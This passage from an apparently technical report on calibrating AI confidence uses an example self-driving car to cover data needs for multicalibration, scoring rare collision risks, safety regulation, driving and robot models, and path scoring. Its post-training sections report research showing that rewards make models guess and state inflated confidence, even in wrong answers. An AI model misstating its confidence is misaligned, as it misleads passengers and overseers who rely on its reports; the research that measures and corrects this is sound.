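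Multicalibration can also require more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data any method needs as the permitted error ε shrinks, where ε is the largest ECE over the groups after weighting each by its share of cases. Ordinary calibration needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε². Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as much data for ordinary calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration. The original 2017 algorithm had a bound of 1/ε⁷ when converted to the same measure, so halving ε raised the bound 128-fold.

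Because this error weights each group by its share of cases, a group that makes up 1% of cases can contribute at most 0.01 to it, however wrong its confidence is. To limit the gap to 0.05 inside a group with a 5% share, such as the night attempts with a cyclist, the team would have to set ε at 0.0025.

The team can reduce the number of cases it needs by fixing a short list of groups in advance. The requirement then goes back to 1/ε², multiplied by at most the number of combinations of groups. Three yes-or-no conditions give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. The example team would do well to name a few conditions it has reason to worry about, such as darkness, rain and cyclists, and collect enough cases in each combination.

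Requirements on the severity of harm need still more data. A manufacturer might want the model to predict the average damage in the worst 1% of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk. To do this, the model must first find the threshold where the worst 1% begins. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves that for k quantities, where each depends on the one before, the number of cases needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε^(k+2). Here k is 2, for the threshold and the average, so halving the error takes 16 times as many cases.

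These definitions all measure the gap as a difference between two probabilities, which makes them nearly useless for collision risk. If the true risk is below 1% in every group, a model that always predicts zero risk is multicalibrated with α = 0.01.

### Confidence about rare events

Suppose the team simulates an early version of the example car turning across oncoming traffic. The car has 1,000 collisions in a million turns, a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the model predicts a risk of 1 in 10,000 before each turn. Its ECE is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. Almost any ECE limit designed for answers to questions would allow this error, although the model underestimates the risk by a factor of ten.

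Two other measures help. The ratio of predicted to observed events is the sum of the reported risks divided by the number of collisions, here 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and lower scores are better. Each collision adds 9.2 to the total if the model reported a risk of 1 in 10,000, and 6.9 if it reported 1 in 1,000. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule.

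| Reported risk (true risk 1 in 1,000) | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.0079 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.001000 | 0.0093 | 0.1 |
| Zero | 0.001 | 0.001000 | Infinite | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.009 | 0.001080 | 0.0146 | 10 |

Reporting a tenth of the true collision risk worsens the Brier score by less than 0.1% and the logarithmic score by 18%. Reporting zero risk also barely affects the Brier score, but a single collision then makes the logarithmic score infinite. AUROC stays the same when all of a model's risk estimates are divided by ten, so it can't be used to detect this kind of underreporting.

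The last row shows why the team shouldn't rely on any one score. A model that overstates the risk tenfold errs on the side of caution, yet it gets a worse ECE, Brier score and even logarithmic score than a model that understates the risk tenfold. Only the ratio of predicted to observed collisions shows whether a model overstates or understates the risk. For the example car, the team could require this ratio to be at least 80%, and set a looser upper limit to keep the car from stopping needlessly.

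The ratio can hide errors that cancel out, such as understated risk at night and overstated risk by day, so the team has to calculate it separately for each group and each level of reported risk. It is also imprecise when there are few collisions. If ten occur, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 5 to 18, and if none occur, the ratio is undefined. Proving a collision rate directly on real roads would take an enormous amount of driving, so the team would have to rely largely on simulation and on more common events such as hard braking.

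### What road-safety rules ask for

Three technical standards shape how manufacturers argue that an automated car is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, every camera and chip may be working as designed when low sun leads the example car's model to mistake the cyclist for part of the van. Under this standard, developers are asked to search for the conditions that trigger such errors, including conditions they don't yet know of, and to reduce the resulting risk. ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument linking claims about safety to evidence. All three standards describe how to analyse a system and argue that it is safe, but manufacturers must set the acceptable rates themselves.

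EU law also covers hazards that arise without a fault. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from, among other things, missed detections, fog and foreseeable mistakes by road users. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. In the regulation's tests, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid a cyclist who crosses in plain view at no more than 15 kilometres per hour. If something such as a parked van hides the cyclist, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before any impact.

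Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the test is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that ministers will judge this using a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to become safer overall. The government published a draft in June 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft has ten principles, the consultation was to close on 9 September, and the full regime should be in place in the second half of 2027. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* states that any vehicle driving itself for a whole journey will have both an authorised self-driving entity, responsible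 for how it drives, and an operator, whose duties include roadworthiness and responding to breakdowns.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving, provisionally number 185, is still a draft. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force about a month after the June vote, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

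It too requires the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it leaves the manufacturer to prove this. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority reviews, in place of fixed test procedures. This makes the comparison with a human hard to define precisely. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats the competent driver as a general concept and does not presume that any one method of comparison is better. A manufacturer could compare crash rates with those of a driving population, or compare the car's reactions with a model of how a good driver behaves. These methods can give different results because a driving population includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. The working group has both the competent-driver assessment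 and end-to-end systems on its agenda for December 2026.

None of the legal tests quoted here mentions confidence. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk and the British test of self-driving both concern what the vehicle does, so a car that reported no confidence could in principle satisfy them. Calibration becomes necessary when a manufacturer's own safety argument depends on it. If the safety case for the example car relies on the car slowing down whenever its estimated collision risk exceeds a threshold, the manufacturer has to show that the estimate is right at that threshold, in the dark and near cyclists as well as on average, and an authority reviewing the case can ask for the evidence.

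### What is asked of a general language model

A general language model faces no comparable test before release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't limit the rate of wrong answers. A developer would also struggle to set such a limit, because the same model may write a poem or suggest a drug dose, and the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the user does with it.

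Developers have not filled the gap voluntarily. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review is illustrative rather than complete, but the omission has little technical excuse, since most of those benchmarks already judge each answer right or wrong and the model's confidence in each answer is easy to collect. The two researchers want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. For models that act through software tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the measures for a release decision according to the intended use, which is closer to how vehicle regulators work.

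The example car's team therefore can't assume that the usual chatbot requirements cover the language domain. The EU definition of operational safety includes foreseeable errors by the vehicle's occupants. A passenger who opens the door into a cyclist's path because the car said it was safe arguably makes such an error. If so, the car's answer belongs in the vehicle's safety case, with a limit strict enough for the harm it could cause.

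## Measuring confidence in answers and in actions

To test the example car against its requirements, the team needs a confidence for every output, so it must first choose a source for each confidence.

### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities are the easiest measure of confidence to obtain. The model already computes them, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, provided the supplier exposes them. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can be used directly as the confidence. Confidence in a full sentence is harder to measure. If the example car's answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, their product is only 0.36. The answer may still be almost certainly right, because phrasings with the same meaning, such as "a cyclist is coming" and "there's a bike beside us", split the probability between them. Averaging the 20 probabilities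 avoids this problem, but the average is not the probability of any particular event.

The method also works for robot models that output actions as tokens. OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, uses one token for each of seven action dimensions, such as a wrist rotation or the opening of the gripper. To measure confidence in an action, Zollo and Zemel take the probability of the chosen token in each dimension and average the seven probabilities.

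The model can also state its confidence in words, such as "9 out of 10". This takes a few extra tokens and works even when the supplier hides the probabilities. But the number is generated text, and training may have taught the model which numbers usually suit which questions without teaching it to check the answer. Zollo and Zemel doubt that current robot models could usefully answer a question about their confidence in an action.

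Measuring agreement among repeated samples doesn't require access to the model's internals either. The team asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If eight do, the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten times the computing, plus a way to judge whether two sentences agree. It also misses any error that the samples share. If glare hides the cyclist, the model may describe the road as clear in all ten answers. The method doesn't extend to completed actions, because a real car can't repeat the same ten seconds of driving.

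It can, however, plan them ten times. A model that generates paths from noise outputs a different path for each sample of noise, and a wide spread suggests uncertainty. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how the first Alpamayo outputs several reasoning texts with one path for each, so an extra path can also require an extra text. At the speed of Alpamayo 2 Edge, generating ten paths from scratch, one after another, would take nearly two seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 25 metres. Sharing work between samples reduces the time but needs memory. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) had to generate 16 Alpamayo-1.5 paths one at a time because the graphics processor ran out of memory. The paper also notes that the released model has no score for ranking its paths. An engineer therefore has to work out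 what their spread means.

### Five models on four sets of driving questions

The most direct evidence on confidence in answers comes from *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026). They tested three general models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and two built for driving (DriveFusionQA-4B and Alpamayo-1.5). DriveFusionQA-4B answers questions about traffic scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 also plans paths, but in this study it only answered questions.

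The questions came from four sets. One has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, and another has open questions about scenes filmed by several cameras, such as how many cars are visible. The team used about 1,000 questions from each. A third set of similar size has questions about distances and directions. The fourth tests spatial reasoning from a single camera, but its 50 questions are too few for firm conclusions.

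The team then repeated the tests on damaged images. They added a bright patch to simulate glare, a haze for fog, a horizontal smear for motion blur, and two to four blurred ovals for an obstructed lens. The table gives results in percent, so an AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| | Theory test: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Multi-camera: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | With glare: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
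| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 21.5 | 53.6 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 67.0 | 29.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 19.5 | 55.1 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 29.8 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 21.9 | 51.3 | 44.5 | 29.5 | 64.7 | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 13.5 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 23.8 | 61.6 | 36.4 | 22.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 45.5 | 24.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 19.1 | 51.7 | 45.1 | 21.9 |

Calibration on one driving task does not carry over to another. With clean images, Qwen3.5-9B has an ECE of 21.5% on the theory test and 49.5% on the multi-camera questions. Alpamayo-1.5 has the highest ECE of the five models on the theory test and the lowest on the multi-camera questions. On questions about distances and directions, its ECE is 56.6% and its accuracy is 9.5%. All of these questions are about traffic, so a single calibration figure for "driving questions" would depend mainly on which ones the tester chose.

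Glare made Qwen3.5-9B's calibration much worse, apparently because its confidence did not fall with its accuracy. On the multi-camera questions, glare lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. If the model was overconfident in every group of answers, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 92% for clean images and 93% with glare. When the lens was partly blocked, Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.6%, and by the same calculation its mean confidence also fell, from 69% to 64%, though it was still overconfident.

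On the theory test, no kind of damage lowered any model's accuracy by more than about two points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. Many of those questions depend on knowing the rules of the road, so a model may answer them correctly without seeing much of the image. This kind of test is little help in predicting how the example car's confidence would change in fog.

DriveFusionQA-4B has the lowest ECE on the theory test, at 13.5%, but its AUROC is 49%, which suggests that its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues calculated AUROC from a separate uncertainty score, which combines the spread of the token probabilities with a measure of how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer. They do not state how they obtained the confidence used for the ECE, so the two metrics may be based on different scores.

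The Brier scores avoid this difficulty, because they and the ECE measure the same kind of stated probability. Giving every answer by Qwen3.5-9B on the theory test a confidence of 0.558, the model's accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.558 × 0.442 = 0.247. The model's own confidence scored 0.293, which is worse. On all four sets of clean images, the unadjusted confidences of all five models scored worse than a constant equal to the model's accuracy. Choosing that constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but it gives no information about which answers are wrong.

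More accurate answers don't necessarily come with more reliable confidence estimates either. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that emphasises the parts of the image a model attends to while answering. It raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on the theory test by 7.4 points, but the model's ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse.

### Whether stated confidence reflects the reasoning

Passengers hear only the confidence a model states, so stated confidence needs its own test. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examines whether the number a model states depends on the reasoning before it. Yang, Han and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, with VL-Calibration, a version that other researchers had trained to state calibrated confidence. Both models describe the image, reason in writing, answer, and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. VL-Calibration gives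 separate scores for what it saw and for its reasoning.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced part of this text with a different version and measured how far the model's probabilities for each score moved. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and counted confidence as nearly unchanged if the divergence was at most 0.1. Replacing the image description left confidence nearly unchanged in about 40% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and in 82–90% for VL-Calibration. Replacing the reasoning had more effect, leaving confidence nearly unchanged in 18–23% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 34–48% for VL-Calibration.

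They also blocked the model's access to a growing share of its own text. Confidence fell slightly until 75% of the text was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden. They then looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of VL-Calibration's texts. On average, its confidence was no lower just after such a phrase than just before.

The last column of the next table is the model's mean confidence with its own reasoning visible minus its mean confidence with the reasoning hidden. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over ten benchmarks.

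| | ECE | AUROC | Effect of own reasoning on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 0.432 | 0.537 | +0.043 |
| VL-Calibration, 4 billion | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 0.402 | 0.561 | +0.079 |
| VL-Calibration, 8 billion | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 |

Calibration training cut the ECE by about three quarters or more and greatly improved discrimination, so the trained model's stated confidence is useful. But this information seems to come mostly from the question and the image, for instance from how hard such questions usually are, and hardly at all from the particular line of reasoning. When the passenger asks whether it is safe to open the door, the example car might therefore state a confidence that is right on average for questions about doors, and state the same number on the one occasion when its reasoning treats the moving cyclist as parked.

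The small negative values matter less than the size of the effect. A model never sees completely hidden reasoning in training, so its confidence in that condition may be arbitrary. Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test by planting one error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The error lowered confidence, as it should, but only by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The average drop was 0.053 in the smaller VL-Calibration model and 0.065 in the larger one, and both drops were larger before calibration training, at 0.059 and 0.084. Most of the questions were mathematical, and none of the ten benchmarks concerns driving.

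### Why a likely next action can belong to a failing task

An answer is right or wrong when the car gives it, but the success of an action depends on what happens afterwards. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the number that an agent should report at step t as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t),

where Y is 1 if the whole task succeeds and H_t is everything the agent has observed and done so far. In principle, an engineer could estimate it by restarting the task many times from the same point and counting the successes. A calibrated agent's confidence should fall after a harmful action and rise when new evidence is reassuring.

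The probability that a model gives its next action is a different quantity, and it can be lower or higher than the chance of success. If the example car could safely pass the van now or wait behind it, the model may give each option a probability of 0.5, although either would end well 99 times in 100. If the car is stuck on a kerb, the model may give a probability of 0.99 to keeping the wheels still, the obvious action, although the car has no chance of completing the trip. Small risks also accumulate. If a manoeuvre takes 100 steps, each step independently has a 0.99 chance of being right, and one mistake ruins it, the manoeuvre succeeds 37% of the time.

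Zollo and Zemel nevertheless see reason to expect some connection, because a robot model tends to give high probabilities to its actions in familiar situations, where it also tends to succeed, and lower ones when the scene is ambiguous or unlike its training data. They therefore use the action probability as an estimate of the chance of success and test how accurate it is.

A known weakness of measuring confidence at each step is that it can stay high while an agent makes no progress. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this in navigation agents that turn back and forth or stall near a distracting object. Its alternative ignores most of the model's internals. It predicts the distance to the goal, assuming the agent keeps approaching at a steady speed, and raises the uncertainty when the real distance departs from the prediction, the route is wasteful or the agent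 keeps reversing.

Over 300 simulated episodes with GPT-4o, this score ranked failures above successes almost perfectly. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the score partly contains the outcome it is supposed to predict. It includes how much of the initial distance remained at the end, and an episode counts as a success if the agent finishes within a metre of the goal. To be useful in the example car, the score would have to predict failure well using data from only the first half of a trip.

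Raghu and colleagues propose scoring the confidence at each step against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and adding up the scores with fixed weights. An agent gets the best average total only by reporting q_t at every step. Scoring only a run's mean or lowest confidence loses this property, because many different sequences have the same mean or minimum.

They also extend the method to runs that stop before the outcome is known, for example because they reach a step limit. The extension assumes that the reason for stopping was unrelated to how the run was going. A test driver who brakes because a crash looks likely violates that assumption, so the example car's team can't use the extension to infer what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

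### Robot confidence before and during a task

Zollo and Zemel measured how closely the probabilities that models assign to actions match their success in controlling a simulated robot arm. They tested four model families that output tokens. OpenVLA and MolmoAct use separate tokens for each dimension of an action. UniVLA outputs four tokens from a learned code, and a decoder converts them into a movement. NORA compresses several successive movements into one sequence of tokens.

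Each of the four models attempted four suites of household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer, making 16 combinations of model and suite. Each suite had ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, for a total of 500 trials. The researchers also tested versions of OpenVLA with less precise weights, which need less memory, on three of the suites. This added six combinations, bringing the total to 22. They measured each model's confidence before the robot's first movement, when a warning is most useful.

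For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, a higher success rate generally went with a lower expected calibration error. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear relationship, so an engineer can't assume that a more capable robot model will also be better calibrated. Zollo and Zemel suggest that training rewards OpenVLA and MolmoAct directly for giving the right probability to each dimension of a movement, whereas the tokens in UniVLA and NORA are less directly connected to what the arm does. This explanation is plausible, but the four model families differ in many other ways.

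The Brier score improved with success in all four families, but this is a weaker finding because a model that succeeds 95% of the time can hardly get a bad Brier score if its confidence is usually high. To see how much this explained the pattern, the researchers compared each model's score with the score it would get if its confidence were always equal to its mean. The match between mean confidence and success rate explained part, but not all, of the pattern.

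They then tracked confidence through the task, using OpenVLA in six settings and UniVLA in additional ones. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway. By then the robot had seen more of the scene, and the gap in confidence between trials that later succeeded and those that failed was usually widest. After that, calibration levelled off or got worse again. Confidence could stay high after the task had irreversibly failed, because the model still had high confidence in its next movement.

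Averaging every confidence since the start of the task improved the Brier score throughout but generally made the ECE worse. The average separated failures from successes better, but it stayed far too high for trials that were almost certain to fail.

The researchers measured progress as a fraction of each trial's eventual length, so the halfway point is only known after the trial ends. A robot would need its own estimate of progress to know when its confidence is most reliable. The ECE also differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions of the same movement. Zollo and Zemel reduced the overall calibration error by correcting each dimension separately and by averaging over rephrased instructions.

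The study tested only models that output tokens, in simulation and on tasks close to the training data. It has no results for models such as Alpamayo, which generate their paths from noise.

### Scoring the spread of driving paths

The most common measure for paths is the distance between the model's path and the one a human driver took. For the best-of-six error, written minADE₆, the model outputs six candidate paths. The tester averages each candidate's distance from the driver's path over all points in time, then keeps the smallest of the six averages.

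*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) uses this measure to compare a 1-billion-parameter driving model of the same name with the Alpamayo family. Over five sets of recorded drives, BADAS-3.0 had a best-of-six error of 0.95 metres when it was given the car's speed, and Alpamayo 2 Super had 1.69 metres. On recordings from the cameras that both models had trained on, the errors were 0.93 metres for BADAS-3.0 and 0.96 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super. Nearly all of the difference came from cameras new to both models, so the comparison is useful evidence about distribution shift but not about calibration.

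To calculate best-of-six error, the tester picks the best path after seeing what happened, while a car must choose before. Suppose the closest of six candidates ends half a metre from where the driver ended up. The error is the same whether the model gave that candidate a probability of 0.9 or 0.01. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a variant that adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the distance at the end of the path, where p is the probability of the closest candidate. The score would then be 0.51 for a probability of 0.9 and 1.48 for 0.01. This is an improvement, but the balance between the two terms is arbitrary because the variant adds metres to a squared probability.

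Many models attach no probabilities to their paths, so the samples have to represent the uncertainty. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, analyse this case for simulators of how one driver follows another. They prove that a model scores better on the average squared error of its sampled paths when those paths vary too little. If only the error of the closest path is counted, the amount of variation that scores best can depend on how many paths the tester draws.

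They recommend the energy score,

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the observed path, X and X′ are two independent samples from the model, and E is the average over samples. Lower is better. The first term measures how far the samples are from what happened, and the second gives credit for spread. The energy score is strictly proper, which means that on average only the true distribution of paths gets the best score.

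In an invented set of 100 scenes like the one with the van, a human driver goes past in 90 and is 30 metres ahead after three seconds. In the other ten, the driver waits for the cyclist and is only 10 metres ahead. Three models predict the driver's position at that point, and all scores are in metres.

| Model's prediction | Average error of one path | Best of six | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
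| Goes 90%, waits 10% (true) | 3.6 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| Goes 50%, waits 50% | 10 | 0.31 | 5 |
| Always goes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The model that never waits for the cyclist has the lowest average error. The model that waits half the time has the lowest best-of-six error, because six samples from it almost always include both outcomes. Only the energy score ranks the true model first.

The tester estimates the first term by averaging the distances from the N sampled paths to the observed path, and the second by averaging the distances between all pairs of different samples and halving the result. Zhou and colleagues show that this estimate is right on average for any N of at least two, so drawing more paths reduces the noise without changing which model scores best on average. In their tests on recorded drivers, simulators fitted with the energy score predicted better than those fitted with the other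 sample-based measures, but the predicted range was still too narrow. The score is less sensitive to how errors at different moments are related, so they add a second measure for this.

The number of candidates varies between studies. BADAS-3.0 uses six, *AeroCast* (2026), which predicts the paths of flying obstacles, uses five, and *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses 80. The error of the best candidate isn't comparable across different numbers, since extra candidates can only lower the minimum. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a study of pedestrian paths, warns that a lower best-of-20 error doesn't necessarily mean better calibrated probabilities.

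*AeroCast* also checks calibration more directly by measuring coverage, which is how often the true position falls within a region defined by the model's predicted spread. A 90% region should contain the true position in 90% of cases. If the example car's 90% region contains it only 70 times in 100, the spread is too narrow.

Even paths with a perfect energy score and perfect coverage would only vary as human drivers' paths do. Goldshmidt and colleagues make a similar point about the scores that BADAS-3.0 learns for its six candidate paths. Training rewards the model for identifying the path closest to the driver's, even when that driver crashed, so they train another component to prefer paths that avoid other road users. The model also outputs a collision risk, which they evaluate by average precision. Like AUROC, average precision depends only on how the cases rank, so it can't reveal whether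 the model understates the risk.

The car's requirements concern the chance of going ten seconds without a collision. To estimate it, the team could sample 20 paths, simulate each one against the predicted movements of other road users, and count the share that hit something. But if the model has missed the cyclist, all 20 paths may go straight through her and the estimated risk will be zero. With 20 samples, the estimate also can't fall between zero and 5%, while the target is one collision in 12 million manoeuvres. The spread of paths can help identify unusually uncertain moments, but it can't measure the collision rate.

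Better calibrated path predictions may also change how a vehicle drives. In simulations of a robot among pedestrians, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that lower distance error did not necessarily improve planning, and that small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference. With calibrated predictions, the robot sometimes waited or took a longer route around people. The example car would likewise make somewhat slower trips but leave the cyclist more room.

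### A checklist for reading a calibration figure

- Find the event, such as a correct answer, a correct next movement or a completed task.
- Find the source of the confidence. If a study reports both ECE and AUROC, check that it calculated them from the same numbers.
- Check when the tester took the confidence. A figure from the middle of a task comes too late for a decision about whether to start.
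- Compare the test conditions with the intended use, including the type of question, the cameras and the weather. A result from simulation needs confirmation on the real vehicle.
- Look at the number of cases in each group. With 500 trials in 12 groups, each has about 42. At a true success rate of 80%, the observed rate in a group that size typically varies by about 6 percentage points through chance alone.
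- Ask for the accuracy and the Brier score alongside the ECE. A useful confidence should get a better Brier score than a constant equal to the accuracy.
- Ask whether the error is overconfidence or underconfidence.
- Check whether anyone adjusted the confidence using the same cases that produced the figure. If so, expect a larger error on new ones.
- For paths, find out how many samples the model was allowed and who chose among them. If the tester chose after seeing the outcome, the figure measures the quality of the candidates, and the car's own choice may be much worse.

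## Training for performance without losing calibration

A calibration measurement applies only to the weights that were tested, and further training can change the result. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text, calibrates it best, but most of the training that makes it useful comes later. In post-training, the model learns from examples, human preferences or automatic rewards to answer questions, reason or drive, and its confidence usually becomes less reliable.

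### What pretraining gives and post-training takes away

In pretraining, the loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose "the light turned" continues with "green" in 70% of the training texts and "red" in the rest. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the loss rises to 0.93.

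This calibration largely carries over to multiple-choice answers, but post-training reduces it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. They calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
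|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated, and the smaller model in each family lost more calibration. ECE rose by about 0.16 on average. Most of the increase came from post-training itself, and about 0.03 came from the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the model's. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average depending on how the researchers asked. This difference is relevant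 to the example car because its passenger would hear the model rate its own answers.

Pretraining produces much poorer calibration when models state their confidence in words. When asked for a percentage, the six models had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52 before post-training and between 0.41 and 0.71 afterwards. This measure is strict because it includes the model's confidence in the three wrong options for each question. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had already documented that post-training harms calibration.

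### Why guessing never loses

Automatic training rewards, like most benchmarks, often score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. A right answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0. Suppose a passenger asks the example car when a pharmacy closes, and the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.05 and admitting ignorance gets 0, so training favours guessing. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so the model can state a confidence of 0.99 without penalty.

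Kalai and colleagues proposed a different scoring rule, in which "I don't know" still earns 0 but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points for a chosen threshold t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

Training on human preferences can also push models toward overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which developers train to imitate human raters, favour confident responses whether or not they are right.

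The training algorithm can also increase confidence by itself. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

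*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) explains why this tends to concentrate probability. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, including tokens that did not affect whether it was right, so many tokens become more likely at once. GRPO's limits on the size of each update also favour increases over decreases. In the paper's experiments, the trained model became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

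In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured how its calibration changed. During training, its mean confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, averaged over five tests, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This error counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy.

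The same experiment looks less alarming on other measures. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The reported overconfidence error is larger than the ECE, although the team's formula makes it one part of the ECE. The team presumably calculated the two on different bases. The model also became less overconfident when it stated its confidence in words, with the error falling from 0.426 to 0.363. But this stated confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532.

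### A reward that is highest for honest confidence

Engineers can correct a finished model's confidence, but *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such corrections cannot change what the model has learned to be certain about. The alternative is to include confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

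R = Y − (q − Y)²,

the usual reward for a right answer minus a Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows that the reward is highest when q equals p. Here is the reward for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
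|---|---|---|---|
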